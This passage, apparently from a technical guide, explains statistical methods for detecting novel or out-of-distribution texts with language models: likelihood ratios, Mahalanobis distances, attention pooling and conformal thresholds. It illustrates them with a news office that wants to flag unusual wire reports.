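This suggests comparing a text's surprisal with another number. The best-known way to do this is with a likelihood ratio, which divides the text's likelihood under the model by its likelihood under a second, background model. Ren, Liu and colleagues proposed it in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) to recognise DNA sequences from bacteria absent from the training data. They found that the likelihood depended heavily on general background statistics of the sequences, which are little help in telling whether a bacterium is new.

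The developer trains one model on the familiar data, trains a background model on the same data corrupted with random noise, and subtracts one log-likelihood from the other. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains that the noise should damage the meaningful part of an input more than its background. Both models then capture the background about equally well, so the subtraction cancels it. For wire reports, the developer could replace some of the words at random. A model trained on the altered reports would still learn how often words and punctuation marks occur, but less about which statements follow from which.

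The cancellation depends on a clean division between background and content, which text doesn't have, because "the ministry said" is style in one report and the news in another. The amount of noise is also a guess. With too little, the two models are nearly the same, so the difference between their scores is close to zero for every text. With too much, the background model learns almost nothing, so subtracting its score corrects very little.

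### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

Language models offer a ready-made background model: the general model as it was before fine-tuning. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues score a text by the ratio of its probability under the base model to its probability under a version fine-tuned on the familiar texts. In terms of surprisal, the office would fine-tune a model on past wire reports and compute

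novelty score = average surprisal under the wire model − average surprisal under the general model

A positive score means that learning to predict the wire made the text harder to predict. Invented figures, in bits a token, show how this works:

| Text | Wire model | General model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather warning | 0.8 | 1.8 | −1.0 |
| Jobs report | 2.5 | 3.5 | −1.0 |
| Share prices | 4.5 | 5.5 | −1.0 |
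| Python script | 1.9 | 1.2 | +0.7 |

Perplexity under the wire model would rank the share prices as the most novel text and the script as more familiar than the jobs report. The difference gives the three familiar texts the same score and the script a higher one.

If the designer knew the distribution of the novel texts, the best possible test would be the ratio of a text's probabilities under the familiar and novel distributions. The base model stands in for the unknown novel distribution, on the assumption that novel texts will be ordinary human language. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues note that using likelihood alone involves a stranger assumption, because it is equivalent to using a ratio in which every string of tokens is equally likely in the background. Le Lan and Dinh also favour ratios, because the volume term that distorts densities cancels, but they warn that the background is still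 a guess about what anomalies look like.

The ratio mostly performs well. On the discussion posts and film-review sentences where plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.008, the ratio reached 1.000 with the same Llama model. Differences in length may have helped, because evidence that a text is familiar accumulates with every token and the posts were long. However, the ratio also reached 1.000 on a set of film reviews where plain likelihood had reached 0.755, so length is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. On requests to a virtual assistant, where the novel texts were unsupported requests, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.820 to 0.915 with a larger Llama model. A method that also used the category labels reached 0.982.

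The ratio can do worse than plain likelihood, as it did on spam text messages. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on legitimate messages only, and the smaller Llama model separated spam with an AUROC of 0.960 by plain likelihood but only 0.866 by the ratio. They explain that spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters. The base model also gives these misspellings low probabilities, so the subtraction removes the evidence. When they fine-tuned the background model on examples of spam, the ratio's AUROC rose to 1.000. On a collection of emails from the company Enron, however, the ratio reached 0.991 without any spam examples, compared with 0.721 for plain likelihood.

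The same cancellation could hide the bank report. Suppose the wire model and the general model both give the words "lost their account records" a probability of 1 in 10,000 in that sentence. Both add 13.3 bits, so the difference is zero, although these are the words the office wants to notice. If the general model has learned from thrillers and contingency plans and gives the words a probability of 1 in 500, the difference is 4.3 bits in the right direction, which is small in a report of several hundred tokens. The ratio corrects well for texts from another genre, but it may miss an improbable event in the usual genre if both models give it a similar probability.

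Very short texts are another difficulty. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues applied the ratio to questions sent to a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems, with general-knowledge questions as the novel inputs. On two of the three novel sets the AUROC was 0.214 and 0.130, far below chance, which they attribute to the questions being so short. Computing the ratio on the fine-tuned model's answers instead raised the two figures to 0.638 and 0.614. News agencies often send a single line when a big story breaks, so the first report of a banking collapse might be no longer than one of those questions.

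The size of the model also matters. Jin and colleagues, using GPT-2, found the ratio inferior to a rival method. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues later found the reverse with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, so an office should not judge the ratio by a trial on a very small model.

### Flagging text that is too predictable

If the typical set is the right idea, a detector should raise an alarm when a text is much easier to predict than usual as well as when it is much harder. The two-sided test of Nalisnick and colleagues does this. They first estimate the entropy by averaging the surprisal of the training examples, which worked markedly better in their preliminary trials than averaging over examples that the model generated. For a batch of new inputs, they then compute

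test score = | average surprisal of the batch − estimated entropy |

To set the threshold, they draw many random batches from familiar data held out of training, score each one, and take the 99th percentile of the scores. A new batch with a higher score counts as novel. Almost all of the computation happens before any new input arrives.

With Glow trained on the animals and vehicles, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, at a false alarm rate of about 1%. Performance depended heavily on the model and the data. With PixelCNN trained on clothing, the test caught only 1% of batches of letter images, even at 25 images per batch, because the likelihoods of the clothing and letter images overlapped almost perfectly. With Glow trained on portraits of celebrities, the likelihoods of the portraits and the animal-and-vehicle pictures peaked at nearly the same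 value, and no threshold on the average could separate them.

An office that wants to judge a single report can't use a batch of ten, but the test still works in principle on one text, because a report contains hundreds of tokens to average over. It would probably catch the garbled line that repeats fifty times, and perhaps a long script. It would also flag weather warnings, unless the held-out texts contained enough of them to widen the accepted range. The bank report consists of fluent sentences with the usual attribution, so its average surprisal is likely to fall near the middle of that range, in which case the test would not flag it.

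### Subtracting the entropy at each token

The two-sided test compares every text with one overall average. A finer correction compares each token with the uncertainty at its own position. Before each token the model has a full list of probabilities, and the entropy of that list is the average surprisal that would result if the next token came from the list at random. The corrected value is

excess surprisal = surprisal of the token − entropy at that position

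If a model gives each of the ten possible last digits of a share price a probability of 0.1, the entropy is 3.3 bits and every digit has a surprisal of 3.3 bits. The excess, surprisal minus entropy, is therefore zero, and the price table no longer looks unusual. After "The central bank raised interest", a model might give "rates" a probability of 0.99 and ten other words 0.001 each, for an entropy of 0.11 bits. If "rates" follows, the excess is about −0.1 bits. If one of the other words follows, its surprisal is 9.97 bits and the excess is 9.85 bits.

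For text sampled from the model, the excess averages zero over many tokens. Human writing differs from the model's output, so its average may not be zero, and the office still has to compare each report's excess with that of past reports. Computing the excess also requires the probabilities of all possible next tokens at every position, which a local scoring model supplies in the same pass.

The correction removes the penalty on texts that are inherently hard to predict and reduces the advantage of texts that are easy to predict, but it does not measure whether a text resembles the wire. A script in a language that the model predicts well has little excess surprisal, because the model concentrates its probability on the tokens that actually occur. A detector for such texts would still need a comparison with a wire model. The office can combine the two corrections by computing the excess surprisal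 under each model and subtracting one from the other.

### Scoring only the most surprising tokens

Averaging over a whole text also dilutes local surprises, since a few improbable words hardly change the average of a long article. In the sentence about the locusts, one token contributed two thirds of the surprisal because there were only five tokens. The remedy is to average only the tokens with the highest surprisal, for example the top 5%, which would be 20 tokens in a 400-token report.

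The share should stay fixed, because a score based on the single highest token rises with length. If one token in 1,000 exceeds 15 bits in ordinary text, a 100-token report has about a 10% chance of containing such a token and a 1,000-token report about 63%, so long reports would trigger most of the alarms. Opening tokens also bias a top-5% score more than the plain average, because they can fill much of the top 5% of a short text. This makes the standing introduction before each report more important.

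The highest surprisals usually have mundane causes, such as the first mention of an unusual surname, a misspelling, a foreign place name or a figure. A football report that names six unfamiliar players may well have a higher top-5% score than the bank report, whose words are all common. Once the bank report has stated that the records are gone, the later statement that no copies survived becomes more probable, because the earlier words are in the model's context. The event may therefore produce high surprisal on only three or four tokens, each no more surprising than a rare surname.

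Subtracting the entropy before sorting removes much of the noise from numbers. Leaving out names removes more, but risks missing a story in which the name is the news. A repeated surname adds much less to the score after its first mention, because the model then gives it a much higher probability. Unlike a single average, the method identifies the words behind a high score. An editor who sees "lost", "account" and "records" marked in the bank report can judge the alarm in seconds, and can just as quickly dismiss one caused by a midfielder's surname.

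## Measuring distance in a model's hidden states

Perplexity depends only on the probabilities a model gives to the tokens of a text. The model computes those probabilities from its hidden states, which contain much more information. The office can use the hidden states to measure how far tonight's report lies from past reports, but it needs a way to turn a whole report into one point and a way to measure the distance between points.

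### From hidden states to one number

The office carries out the first four of these steps once, before any new report arrives.

1. Run every reference text through the scoring model and save the hidden states.
2. Choose one layer and discard the states from the others.
3. Average the states over the tokens of each text, which gives one embedding per text.
4. Compute the mean of these embeddings, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ.
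5. For a new report, compute the embedding *z* in the same way and measure its distance from μ.

The covariance matrix is a table with a row and a column for each of the *d* numbers in an embedding. Its diagonal holds the variance of each number, and the other entries record how strongly each pair of numbers rises and falls together. The Mahalanobis distance is

MD(*z*) = (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)

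where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the matrix and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Strictly, this is the squared distance, but Ren and colleagues use the name for it, and squaring doesn't change how the texts rank.

A change of axes makes the formula easier to read. For any covariance matrix there are *d* perpendicular directions along which the reference texts vary without correlation. If *v* is the variance along a direction, then

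MD(*z*) = sum over the directions of (distance from μ along the direction)² / *v*

A deviation counts for a lot where the reference texts barely vary and for little where they vary widely.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one that rose with the share of figures in a report and one that rose with its chattiness. Real hidden states have no such neat meanings. Wire reports vary a lot in how many figures they contain and hardly at all in tone, so let the variances be 4 and 0.25, with a mean of (0, 0) and no correlation. A report full of figures at (3, 0) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9 / 4 = 2.25, and a slightly chatty report at (0, 1.5) has a squared distance of 2.25 / 0.25 = 9. The chatty report is half as far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but it is three standard deviations away, while the other report is only one and a half.

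Correlation also affects the score. If both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, a text at (1, 1) follows the usual pattern and scores about 1.05. A text at (1, −1) is the same straight-line distance from the mean but breaks the pattern, so it scores 20.

The Mahalanobis distance is also a likelihood in disguise. If the reference embeddings follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution, the negative logarithm of the density at *z* is

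−log *p*(*z*) = (*d* / 2) log 2π + ½ log |Σ| + ½ MD(*z*)

where |Σ| is the product of the variances along the *d* directions. The first two terms are the same for every text, so ranking texts by distance is the same as ranking them by how improbable their embeddings are. In the example with variances 4 and 0.25, the density at (3, 0) is about 29 times the density at (0, 1.5).

The score therefore has the same weakness as likelihood in high dimensions. A text at the mean scores 0, which counts as perfectly familiar, although ordinary reports are almost never there. A round-up of forty unrelated stories might be unusually close to the mean, because averaging over them cancels what is particular to each. As with perplexity, a two-sided test could catch such texts.

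### Subtracting the distance to a background

Some deviations are common in all kinds of writing. A report full of figures is unusual for the wire, but plenty of web pages are full of figures too. Ren and colleagues correct for this by fitting a second mean and covariance to a broad background set of web pages and subtracting the distance to it:

relative Mahalanobis distance = MD to the reference set − MD to the background set

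Suppose the background in the two-number example has the same mean, (0, 0), but a variance of 4 in both directions, because web pages differ as much in chattiness as in their share of figures. The table adds a third report, at (10, 0), which is almost all figures.

| Report | Distance to wire reports | Distance to web pages | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| (0, 1.5) | 9 | 0.56 | 8.44 |
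| (10, 0) | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The correction removes the penalty on the first report and keeps nearly all of the second report's score. It also gives the third report a score of 0, although that report is five standard deviations from the mean of each set. Like the ratio of two language models, subtracting a background cancels anything equally unusual for the web and the wire. If an unprecedented event moves an embedding in a direction where neither set varies much, both distances rise and the difference may stay small. The office should therefore keep the plain distance as well as the relative one.

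Ren and colleagues treat a negative relative distance as a sign that a text is close to the reference set and a positive one as a sign that it is novel. Zero is only an approximate boundary, because half the relative distance differs from the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities by a constant that depends on how spread out each set is. For example, the relative distance is 0 at (3, 0), but the wire's density there is four times the web's.

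The version that scores summaries instead of articles fits the reference Gaussian to human-written summaries and the background Gaussian to the model's own summaries of web pages. This removes the need for human summaries of the web pages. It also includes some of the model's typical failures in the background data, so a failed summary resembles the background more than the reference.

### Estimating the covariance

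Hofmann and colleagues needed at least 1,024 background texts to compute the relative distance, because their embeddings have 1,024 dimensions and the covariance matrix has no inverse with fewer texts than dimensions.

Having somewhat more texts than dimensions makes the calculation possible but not accurate. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction, and the office estimates it from 10,000 texts with embeddings of 2,560 numbers. By chance, the texts will vary less in some directions than in others, so the estimated variances will range from about 0.24 to 2.27. The formula divides by these estimates, so it multiplies a new text's squared deviations by about four in the directions with the smallest estimates. With 100,000 texts, the estimates range from about 0.71 to 1.35.

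The usual remedy is regularisation. Barkley and colleagues add a small constant λ to every diagonal entry of the covariance matrix, which adds λ to the variance in every direction. If the estimated variance in one direction is 0.0001 and a new report deviates by 0.05, that direction alone contributes 25 to the score without the constant. With λ = 0.001 it contributes about 2.3, while the contribution of a direction with a variance of 4 barely changes. The constant also makes the matrix invertible however few texts there are.

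Too large a constant λ may remove information that helps detect novel inputs. In *Dissecting Mahalanobis*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) studied the distance in a wide range of image models and measured how much each direction contributed to detection. One model made the fewest errors when they used only the half of the directions in which familiar images varied least. Adding λ reduces the weight of these directions the most, and keeping only the directions of greatest variance drops them entirely.

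The office can choose λ without any novel texts. It fits the mean and covariance on most of the reference set, computes the average Gaussian log-likelihood of the held-out reports, and keeps the λ that maximises it. The log |Σ| term grows with λ, so a λ that is too large lowers the likelihood, as does one that is too small.

Odd texts in the reference set also distort the covariance. If 10,000 reports have a variance of 1 in some direction, one garbled transmission 100 units from the mean in that direction adds 100² / 10,000 = 1, which doubles the variance. Any later report's deviation in that direction then counts half as much toward its squared distance as it should. It helps to read the highest-scoring reference texts, remove the faulty ones and fit again.

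### Rescaling the vectors

The formula treats familiar embeddings as samples from a single Gaussian distribution. Janiak and colleagues note that deep network features often have heavy tails (more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce) and that the vectors differ widely in length. A variant called Mahalanobis++ therefore rescales each vector to length 1 before fitting the mean and covariance. The vectors (30, 40) and (3, 4) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only their direction affects the result.

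Rescaling the vectors helps when their length varies for reasons unrelated to novelty, and hurts when novel inputs produce vectors of unusual length. Janiak and colleagues replaced the choice of whether to rescale with an adjustable setting, β. A value of 0 leaves the vectors unchanged, 1 gives Mahalanobis++, and negative values spread them further apart. The best β differed between models, so they trained a simple regression to predict it from the geometry of the familiar data alone. The predicted value generally did better than fixing β at 0 or 1. That result comes from image classifiers, so an office using a language model would have to check whether it holds for text.

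### What the average hides

Averaging the token states conveniently turns a text of any length into a vector of fixed length, but it discards how the tokens differ from one another. Hofmann and colleagues built an example with two tokens per text and two numbers per token. Every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every novel text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). No token in a novel text is near a familiar token, but both kinds of text average to roughly (0, 0), so the Mahalanobis distance between averages cannot separate them, however many reference texts there are.

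In a long report, dilution matters more than an exact cancellation like this. Suppose ten of the bank report's 400 tokens have states that lie 8 units from the usual ones in some direction. They move the average by 10 × 8 / 400 = 0.2 units. If the averages for ordinary reports have a standard deviation of 0.5 in that direction, this shift adds 0.16 to a score in the thousands. The real effect may be larger, because each token's hidden state depends on the tokens before it, so the statement that the records are gone may also change the states of later tokens.

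### Pooling with attention

AP-OOD, the method of Hofmann and colleagues, keeps the form of the Mahalanobis distance but replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It still sums over directions, but scales each direction by the length of a vector *w* instead of dividing by a variance. In the example with variances 4 and 0.25, the vectors are (0.5, 0) and (0, 2). The report at (3, 0) then scores (0.5 × 3)² = 2.25 and the one at (0, 1.5) scores (2 × 1.5)² = 9, as before.

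The next step changes how the method combines tokens. For each vector *w*, it takes the dot product of *w* with every token state, called the match. It then averages the matches, weighting each token in proportion to e^(β × match), with the weights adding up to 1. This β is unrelated to the one for rescaling vectors. When it is 0, all tokens have equal weight, and for texts of equal length the method can reproduce the ordinary Mahalanobis distance exactly. As β rises, the tokens that match *w* best dominate the average.

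The method computes the normal value for each direction by pooling the tokens of all reference texts in the same way, as though they formed one long text. A direction's score is the squared difference between the new text's pooled value and this normal value, and the novelty score is the sum of these scores over all directions.

With *w* = (1, 1) and β = 1, the weighted average separates the familiar and novel texts in the two-token example, which the plain average could not do. In a familiar text the matches are 2 and −2, so the weights are about 0.98 and 0.02 and the pooled value is 1.93. The reference texts all have the same matches, so their pooled value is also 1.93 and the familiar text's score is 0. In a novel text both matches are 0, so the pooled value is 0 and the score is 1.93², or about 3.7.

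The vectors come from training on the reference texts, while the language model stays unchanged. The training minimises

average squared distance of the reference texts − sum over the directions of log (squared length of *w*)

The first term alone would shrink every vector to zero, but the second term favors long vectors. If β is 0 and the reference texts have variance *v* along a given direction, the best squared length is 1 / *v*, which is the scaling in the Mahalanobis formula. However, nothing forces the vectors to point in different directions, and Hofmann and colleagues found that the directions train almost independently. A direction can also use several vectors, which makes it more flexible. With only 10,000 reference texts, a few very flexible directions fitted those texts much more closely than they fitted new familiar texts.

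A direction raises the score when no token matches its vector as well as usual, or when some token matches it far better than usual. The bank report has the usual attribution, weekday and sentence structure, so vectors that pick out these features would match it about as well as usual. Training on ordinary reports may or may not have produced a vector that responds to "lost their account records".

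Hofmann and colleagues call one version of the method unsupervised because it trains only on familiar texts, but they chose β and the number of vectors by testing on web text, so the office would need a background set even for this version. They also found it hard to trace a high score to particular tokens, so an editor would not get the list of suspicious words that surprisal provides. The method takes little computing time. For a batch of 32 texts, it took 6.6 milliseconds, compared with 0.5 for the plain distance and 28 for the part of the summariser that reads the input.

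### Other ways to score an embedding

A single Gaussian describes reference texts poorly when they fall into separate groups. Suppose half the wire's reports are about sport and half are about business. Along one direction, the sport reports are centred at −5 and the business reports at 5, each group with a variance of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 26. A text at 0 therefore scores 0 and looks familiar, even though no reports are near it.

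The original Mahalanobis detector, which Barkley and colleagues trace to 2018, avoids this by using category labels. It computes a separate mean for each category and one covariance for the spread within categories, and it scores a text by its distance to the nearest category mean. The text at 0 then scores 25. The method assumes that labels exist and that every category forms one cloud of about the same shape. It would also flag a report on a football club's bankruptcy, which is ordinary news but lies between sport and business, while the bank report would probably lie well inside the business cloud. With category labels, the relative distance subtracts the distance to a Gaussian fitted to all the familiar texts together and uses no web pages.

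Nearest-neighbour scoring uses a text's distance to the *k*-th closest reference text as its score and assumes nothing about the shape of the groups. With *k* = 1, a single garbled transmission in the reference set makes every similar transmission look familiar. With *k* = 1,000, the value that Ren and colleagues used, any kind of report with only forty past examples looks novel, because its thousandth neighbour is always a different kind of report. The office has to keep every reference embedding, which takes about 1.1 gigabytes for 110,000 reports with 2,560 32-bit numbers each, whereas the covariance matrix takes about 26 megabytes.

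Cosine distance uses only the angle between two embeddings. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A common version scores a text by its angle to the most similar reference text, so it needs no covariance matrix. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) found in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* that it worked even with a single reference text per category. Mahalanobis distance did no better than chance in that setting because one text has no spread to measure.

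Liu and colleagues explain its success by the geometry of the embeddings. In older models such as RoBERTa, the vectors of all sentences lie in a narrow cone, so the angles between them carry little information about content. The average cosine between different sentences was 0.999 for RoBERTa, which corresponds to an angle of less than 3 degrees. For the smallest LLaMA model from Meta, it was between 0.47 and 0.55, or about 60 degrees. Liu and colleagues call the LLaMA embeddings isotropic, meaning that they spread evenly in all directions. But an even spread would give an average near 0, so an average near 0.5 shows that the embeddings still share a direction to a considerable extent.

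The explanation is plausible but incomplete. When discussion-group posts were the familiar texts, cosine distance separated them from other collections equally well with RoBERTa and LLaMA (an AUROC of 0.998 for both), despite RoBERTa's narrow cone. A narrow cone is also easy to correct for. The vectors (100, 1) and (100, −1) have a cosine of 0.9998, but subtracting their mean turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. The Mahalanobis distance subtracts the mean, which may be why it was less affected than cosine distance on RoBERTa's film-review test. With LLaMA and plenty of reference texts, the two distances worked about equally well.

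An office with a background set could instead train a classifier to tell embeddings of wire reports from embeddings of web pages. Ren and colleagues did this with logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, and used that sum as the novelty score. They show that if the reference and background Gaussians have the same covariance, the relative Mahalanobis distance reduces to such a weighted sum. The relative distance is more flexible because it allows the two covariances to differ. In the two-number example, both sets have their mean at (0, 0), so no weighted sum can tell them apart. The relative distance still easily separates the chatty report. AP-OOD can also use a background set, by training its vectors to put web pages far away and reference texts close.

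Like the likelihood ratio, these methods assume that novel texts will look like the background, and Hofmann and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation. In effect, the classifier learns whether a text looks more like wire text or web text, and the bank report looks more like wire text.

ReSCOPED, from Barkley and colleagues, estimates the shape of the familiar region close to the new text. They train a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove random noise, on the reference embeddings. From this network they can compute, at any point, the direction in which the density of familiar embeddings rises and how steeply, a quantity called the score function. They can also compute how quickly it changes from point to point, called the curvature. The detector then computes

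*T* = (steepness)² / curvature

Familiar texts should have similar values of *T*. The detector estimates the distribution of *T* over the reference texts and flags a new text whose value is rare, whether too high or too low.

For a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in each of *d* dimensions, the steepness at a point equals its distance from the origin, and the curvature is *d*. A typical sample has a squared distance of about *d*, so its *T* is about 1. *T* is 0 at the origin, so the detector flags that point. For a two-dimensional Gaussian with a mean of 0 and variances of 4 and 0.25, the steepness is 3 / 4 = 0.75 at (3, 0) and 1.5 / 0.25 = 6 at (0, 1.5). The curvature is 1 / 4 + 1 / 0.25 = 4.25 at both points, so *T* is 0.13 at the first and 8.5 at the second. For non-Gaussian data, the usual value of *T* need not be 1, but Barkley and colleagues found it consistent enough among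 familiar inputs to use.

The method needs no labels and does not assume that embeddings follow a single Gaussian, but it adds a network of about 8 million parameters, which took two minutes to train. It also requires choosing how much noise to add. The paper uses a noise level chosen on a pair of image collections and keeps it unchanged for text, because a broad range of levels worked about equally well in its tests. ReSCOPED still starts from the averaged embedding, so it cannot separate the texts in the two-token example any better than the Mahalanobis distance can.

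### Choosing the layer and the pooling

Researchers commonly use the last layer or the one before it. This may be a problem because, as Liu and colleagues point out, models of this type learn only to predict the next token, so their hidden states specialise in that. After "The ministry said", the state in the last layer may hold more information about which words could come next than about the ministry's announcement. A middle layer may represent the subject better, but this has to be tested for each model. Using more layers does not always improve detection. On BERT, Barkley and colleagues got slightly better detection with one averaged vector than an older method got with features from all twelve layers.

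The choice of pooling depends on where in the text the information is. Liu and colleagues use only the state of the last token, which makes sense for a model that reads from left to right, because only that state can reflect the whole text. It's a natural summary of a one-sentence request, but a wire report often ends with an editor's name or a note on earlier versions, and the last state would then mostly reflect that ending. The office could add a fixed closing phrase, such as "This report is about", and take the state of its final token.

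As with perplexity, averages over few tokens are less stable. When Barkley and colleagues scored a request token by token, the scores were erratic at first and became reliable only as the text approached its full length. Short texts also score too high. Suppose half of the variance among 400-token reports comes from chance differences between tokens and the other half from real differences between reports. The chance part is 20 times larger for 20-token news flashes, so total variance among flashes is 10.5 times that among reports, and a flash would score 10.5 times as high on average, whatever its topic. The office should fit a separate mean and covariance to past flashes.

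Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the embeddings that predict good detection before anyone has collected novel inputs. The best predictor was the product of two measures. One is local intrinsic dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which the data vary around a given point, and the other is how steeply the variances within a category fall off from the largest to the smallest. Categories have to be very tight for novel inputs to fall outside them when the data vary in few directions, but they can be looser when the data vary in many, because novel inputs then have more ways to differ. Across the image models, this product had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the performance of the plain Mahalanobis distance. Classification accuracy was a poor predictor of detection, since models that differed by more than ten percentage points often detected novel images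 about equally well.

These results suggest that an office shouldn't pick its scoring model by its rank on a general leaderboard. The measures are hard to apply directly, because one of them needs category labels and nobody has shown that the relationship holds across the layers of a language model. An easier test is to leave one kind of report, such as all coverage of bankruptcies, out of the reference set and see which layer and pooling method give those reports the highest scores relative to ordinary ones. As with the threshold, the office should keep the final test separate by using different kinds of report.

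Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters little with strong models, because the simple Mahalanobis distance and ReSCOPED performed almost identically on the largest models tested. Both detectors used the same averaged vector, however, so the comparison did not test the effect of pooling. Hofmann and colleagues found large gains from changing the pooling, though mainly on an older summariser with embeddings of 1,024 numbers. An office with limited time would probably gain more from comparing a few layers and pooling methods than from comparing distance formulas.

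## Setting the threshold for an alarm

A Mahalanobis distance of 2,700 or a perplexity of 12 means little until the office knows how often ordinary reports score that high. To turn either score into a decision, the office needs calibration texts, which are familiar texts it kept out of the reference set.

### From a score to a p-value

The simplest threshold is a quantile. The office scores the calibration texts, sorts the scores and takes the value that 95% of them fall below. A new report with a higher score triggers an alarm.

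A conformal p-value applies the same idea and also gives each report a number. For *n* calibration texts,

*p* = (1 + number of calibration texts that score at least as high as the new text) / (*n* + 1)

Suppose the office has 999 calibration texts and 12 of them score at least as high as the bank report. Then *p* = 13 / 1,000 = 0.013. The report triggers an alarm if the office flags p-values of 0.05 or less, but not if the limit is 0.01.

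This works because an ordinary new report's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when ranked with the 999 calibration scores, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top 50. The argument holds for any novelty score and any distribution of scores, as long as the calibration texts and the new text are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The 1 in the formula counts the new text itself, so the p-value can never be zero.

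### What the guarantee covers

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the office might have drawn. The office has only one set, which may contain unusually few odd reports. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the distribution of the true false alarm rate for a single set. With 999 texts and a limit of 5%, it is a Beta(50, 950) distribution, so the true rate usually lies between about 3.7% and 6.4%. With a limit of 1%, the true rate usually lies between about 0.5% and 1.7%, a much wider range relative to the target. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) checked the formula in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* on 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each, and the rates varied as the formula predicts.

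Bates and colleagues also show how to raise the p-values so that, with a chosen probability, the guarantee holds for the particular calibration set the office has. With 1,000 calibration texts and a probability of 90%, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, so the alarm detects fewer novel texts.

The guarantee covers false alarms on familiar texts but does not limit how many novel texts the detector misses. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) makes this point about quantile thresholds. In the extreme case, a detector could ignore the text and assign random scores. Its p-values would still be valid, but it would flag only 5% of novel texts, the same rate as for familiar ones.

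### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose a large service receives a million inputs a day, of which 1,000 are novel. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar texts raises about 50,000 false alarms. If the detector misses 92% of the novel texts, it catches 80, and about 99.8% of its alarms are false. If it misses only 13%, it catches 870, but about 98.3% of its alarms are still false. Hofmann and colleagues measured miss rates close to these for the Mahalanobis distance and AP-OOD, respectively, on articles from another publisher.

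The office has the same problem on a smaller scale. With 300 reports a night, a 5% limit produces about 15 false alarms a night, or 5,500 a year. If an event like the bank collapse occurs once a year, the editor who checks the alarms will probably have stopped reading them before it happens.

A stricter limit reduces false alarms but requires more calibration texts. If the large service still caught 870 novel texts, it would need a false alarm rate of about 0.087% for half of its alarms to be genuine. The smallest possible p-value is 1 / (*n* + 1), so at that rate the service could never raise an alarm with fewer than about 1,150 calibration texts. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) therefore recommends choosing the size of the calibration set based on the smallest p-value needed.

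Even 1,150 texts are too few in practice, because the highest calibration score would set the threshold, leaving about a 14% chance that the true false alarm rate is more than double the target. With 115,000 texts, the threshold would depend on the top 100 scores, and the rate would typically be within about 10% of the target. The large service could collect that many texts in a few hours, but the office would need more than a year of wire reports. The stricter threshold would also miss more novel texts, so the figure of 870 is optimistic.

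Instead of fixing the false alarm rate, the office can limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the night's *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *k* / *m* times the chosen limit, and flags the *k* reports with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the false discovery rate within the limit when all the p-values come from the same calibration set, on average over such sets.

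With 300 reports and a false-alarm share of 10%, a single unusual report needs a p-value of at most 0.1 / 300, or 1 in 3,000, to raise an alarm. With 999 calibration texts, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 1,000, so the bank report could not raise an alarm alone, however strange its score. The office would need at least 2,999 calibration texts for that. On a night with no novel reports, every alarm is false, so the procedure would raise one or more alarms on at most about one such night in ten. Its drawback is that it can't decide until it has the whole night's p-values. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) note in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* that versions that decide as each text arrives are more conservative.

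### How a good AUROC can hide a useless threshold

AUROC summarises a detector's performance over all possible thresholds, including those that would flag half of the familiar texts. It can therefore mislead users who can tolerate only a few false alarms, because only a small part of that range matters to them.

The first detector has an AUROC of 0.90. It scores 10% of the familiar texts, such as tables of share prices, higher than every novel text, and the other 90% lower. A threshold that accepts 95% of the familiar texts falls within the scores of that top 10%, so it catches no novel texts. The second detector scores 20% of the novel texts higher than every familiar text and cannot distinguish the rest from familiar ones. Its AUROC is only 0.60, but it can catch 200 of the large service's 1,000 novel inputs without false alarms.

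Hofmann and colleagues used nearest-neighbour scoring to separate Reddit posts from BBC articles and got an AUROC of 0.945 but an FPR95 of 51%.

AUROC also does not depend on how rare novel texts are. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 whose alarms were correct only 7.6% of the time when attacks made up 2% of cases. By calculation, that would fall to 0.4% if attacks made up 0.1% of cases. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) also warned that AUROC is not ideal when one class is much rarer than the other. The office should ask what share of novel texts a detector catches at the false alarm rate the office can tolerate.

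### Separate thresholds for different kinds of text

A single threshold can produce the right total number of false alarms but distribute them badly. Suppose 30 of the night's 300 reports are one-line news flashes, which get much higher distances than full-length reports. A threshold set for 5% false alarms then raises about 15, all on flashes. The guarantee still holds because it covers only the total, but a full-length bank report would need a greater distance than about half of the flashes to raise an alarm.

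The office can spot this mistake by counting its alarms by report length. Counting them by language might show that most come from reports in a language the scoring model learned poorly. Counting them by publisher might show that most come from a newly added regional agency that lays out its reports differently.

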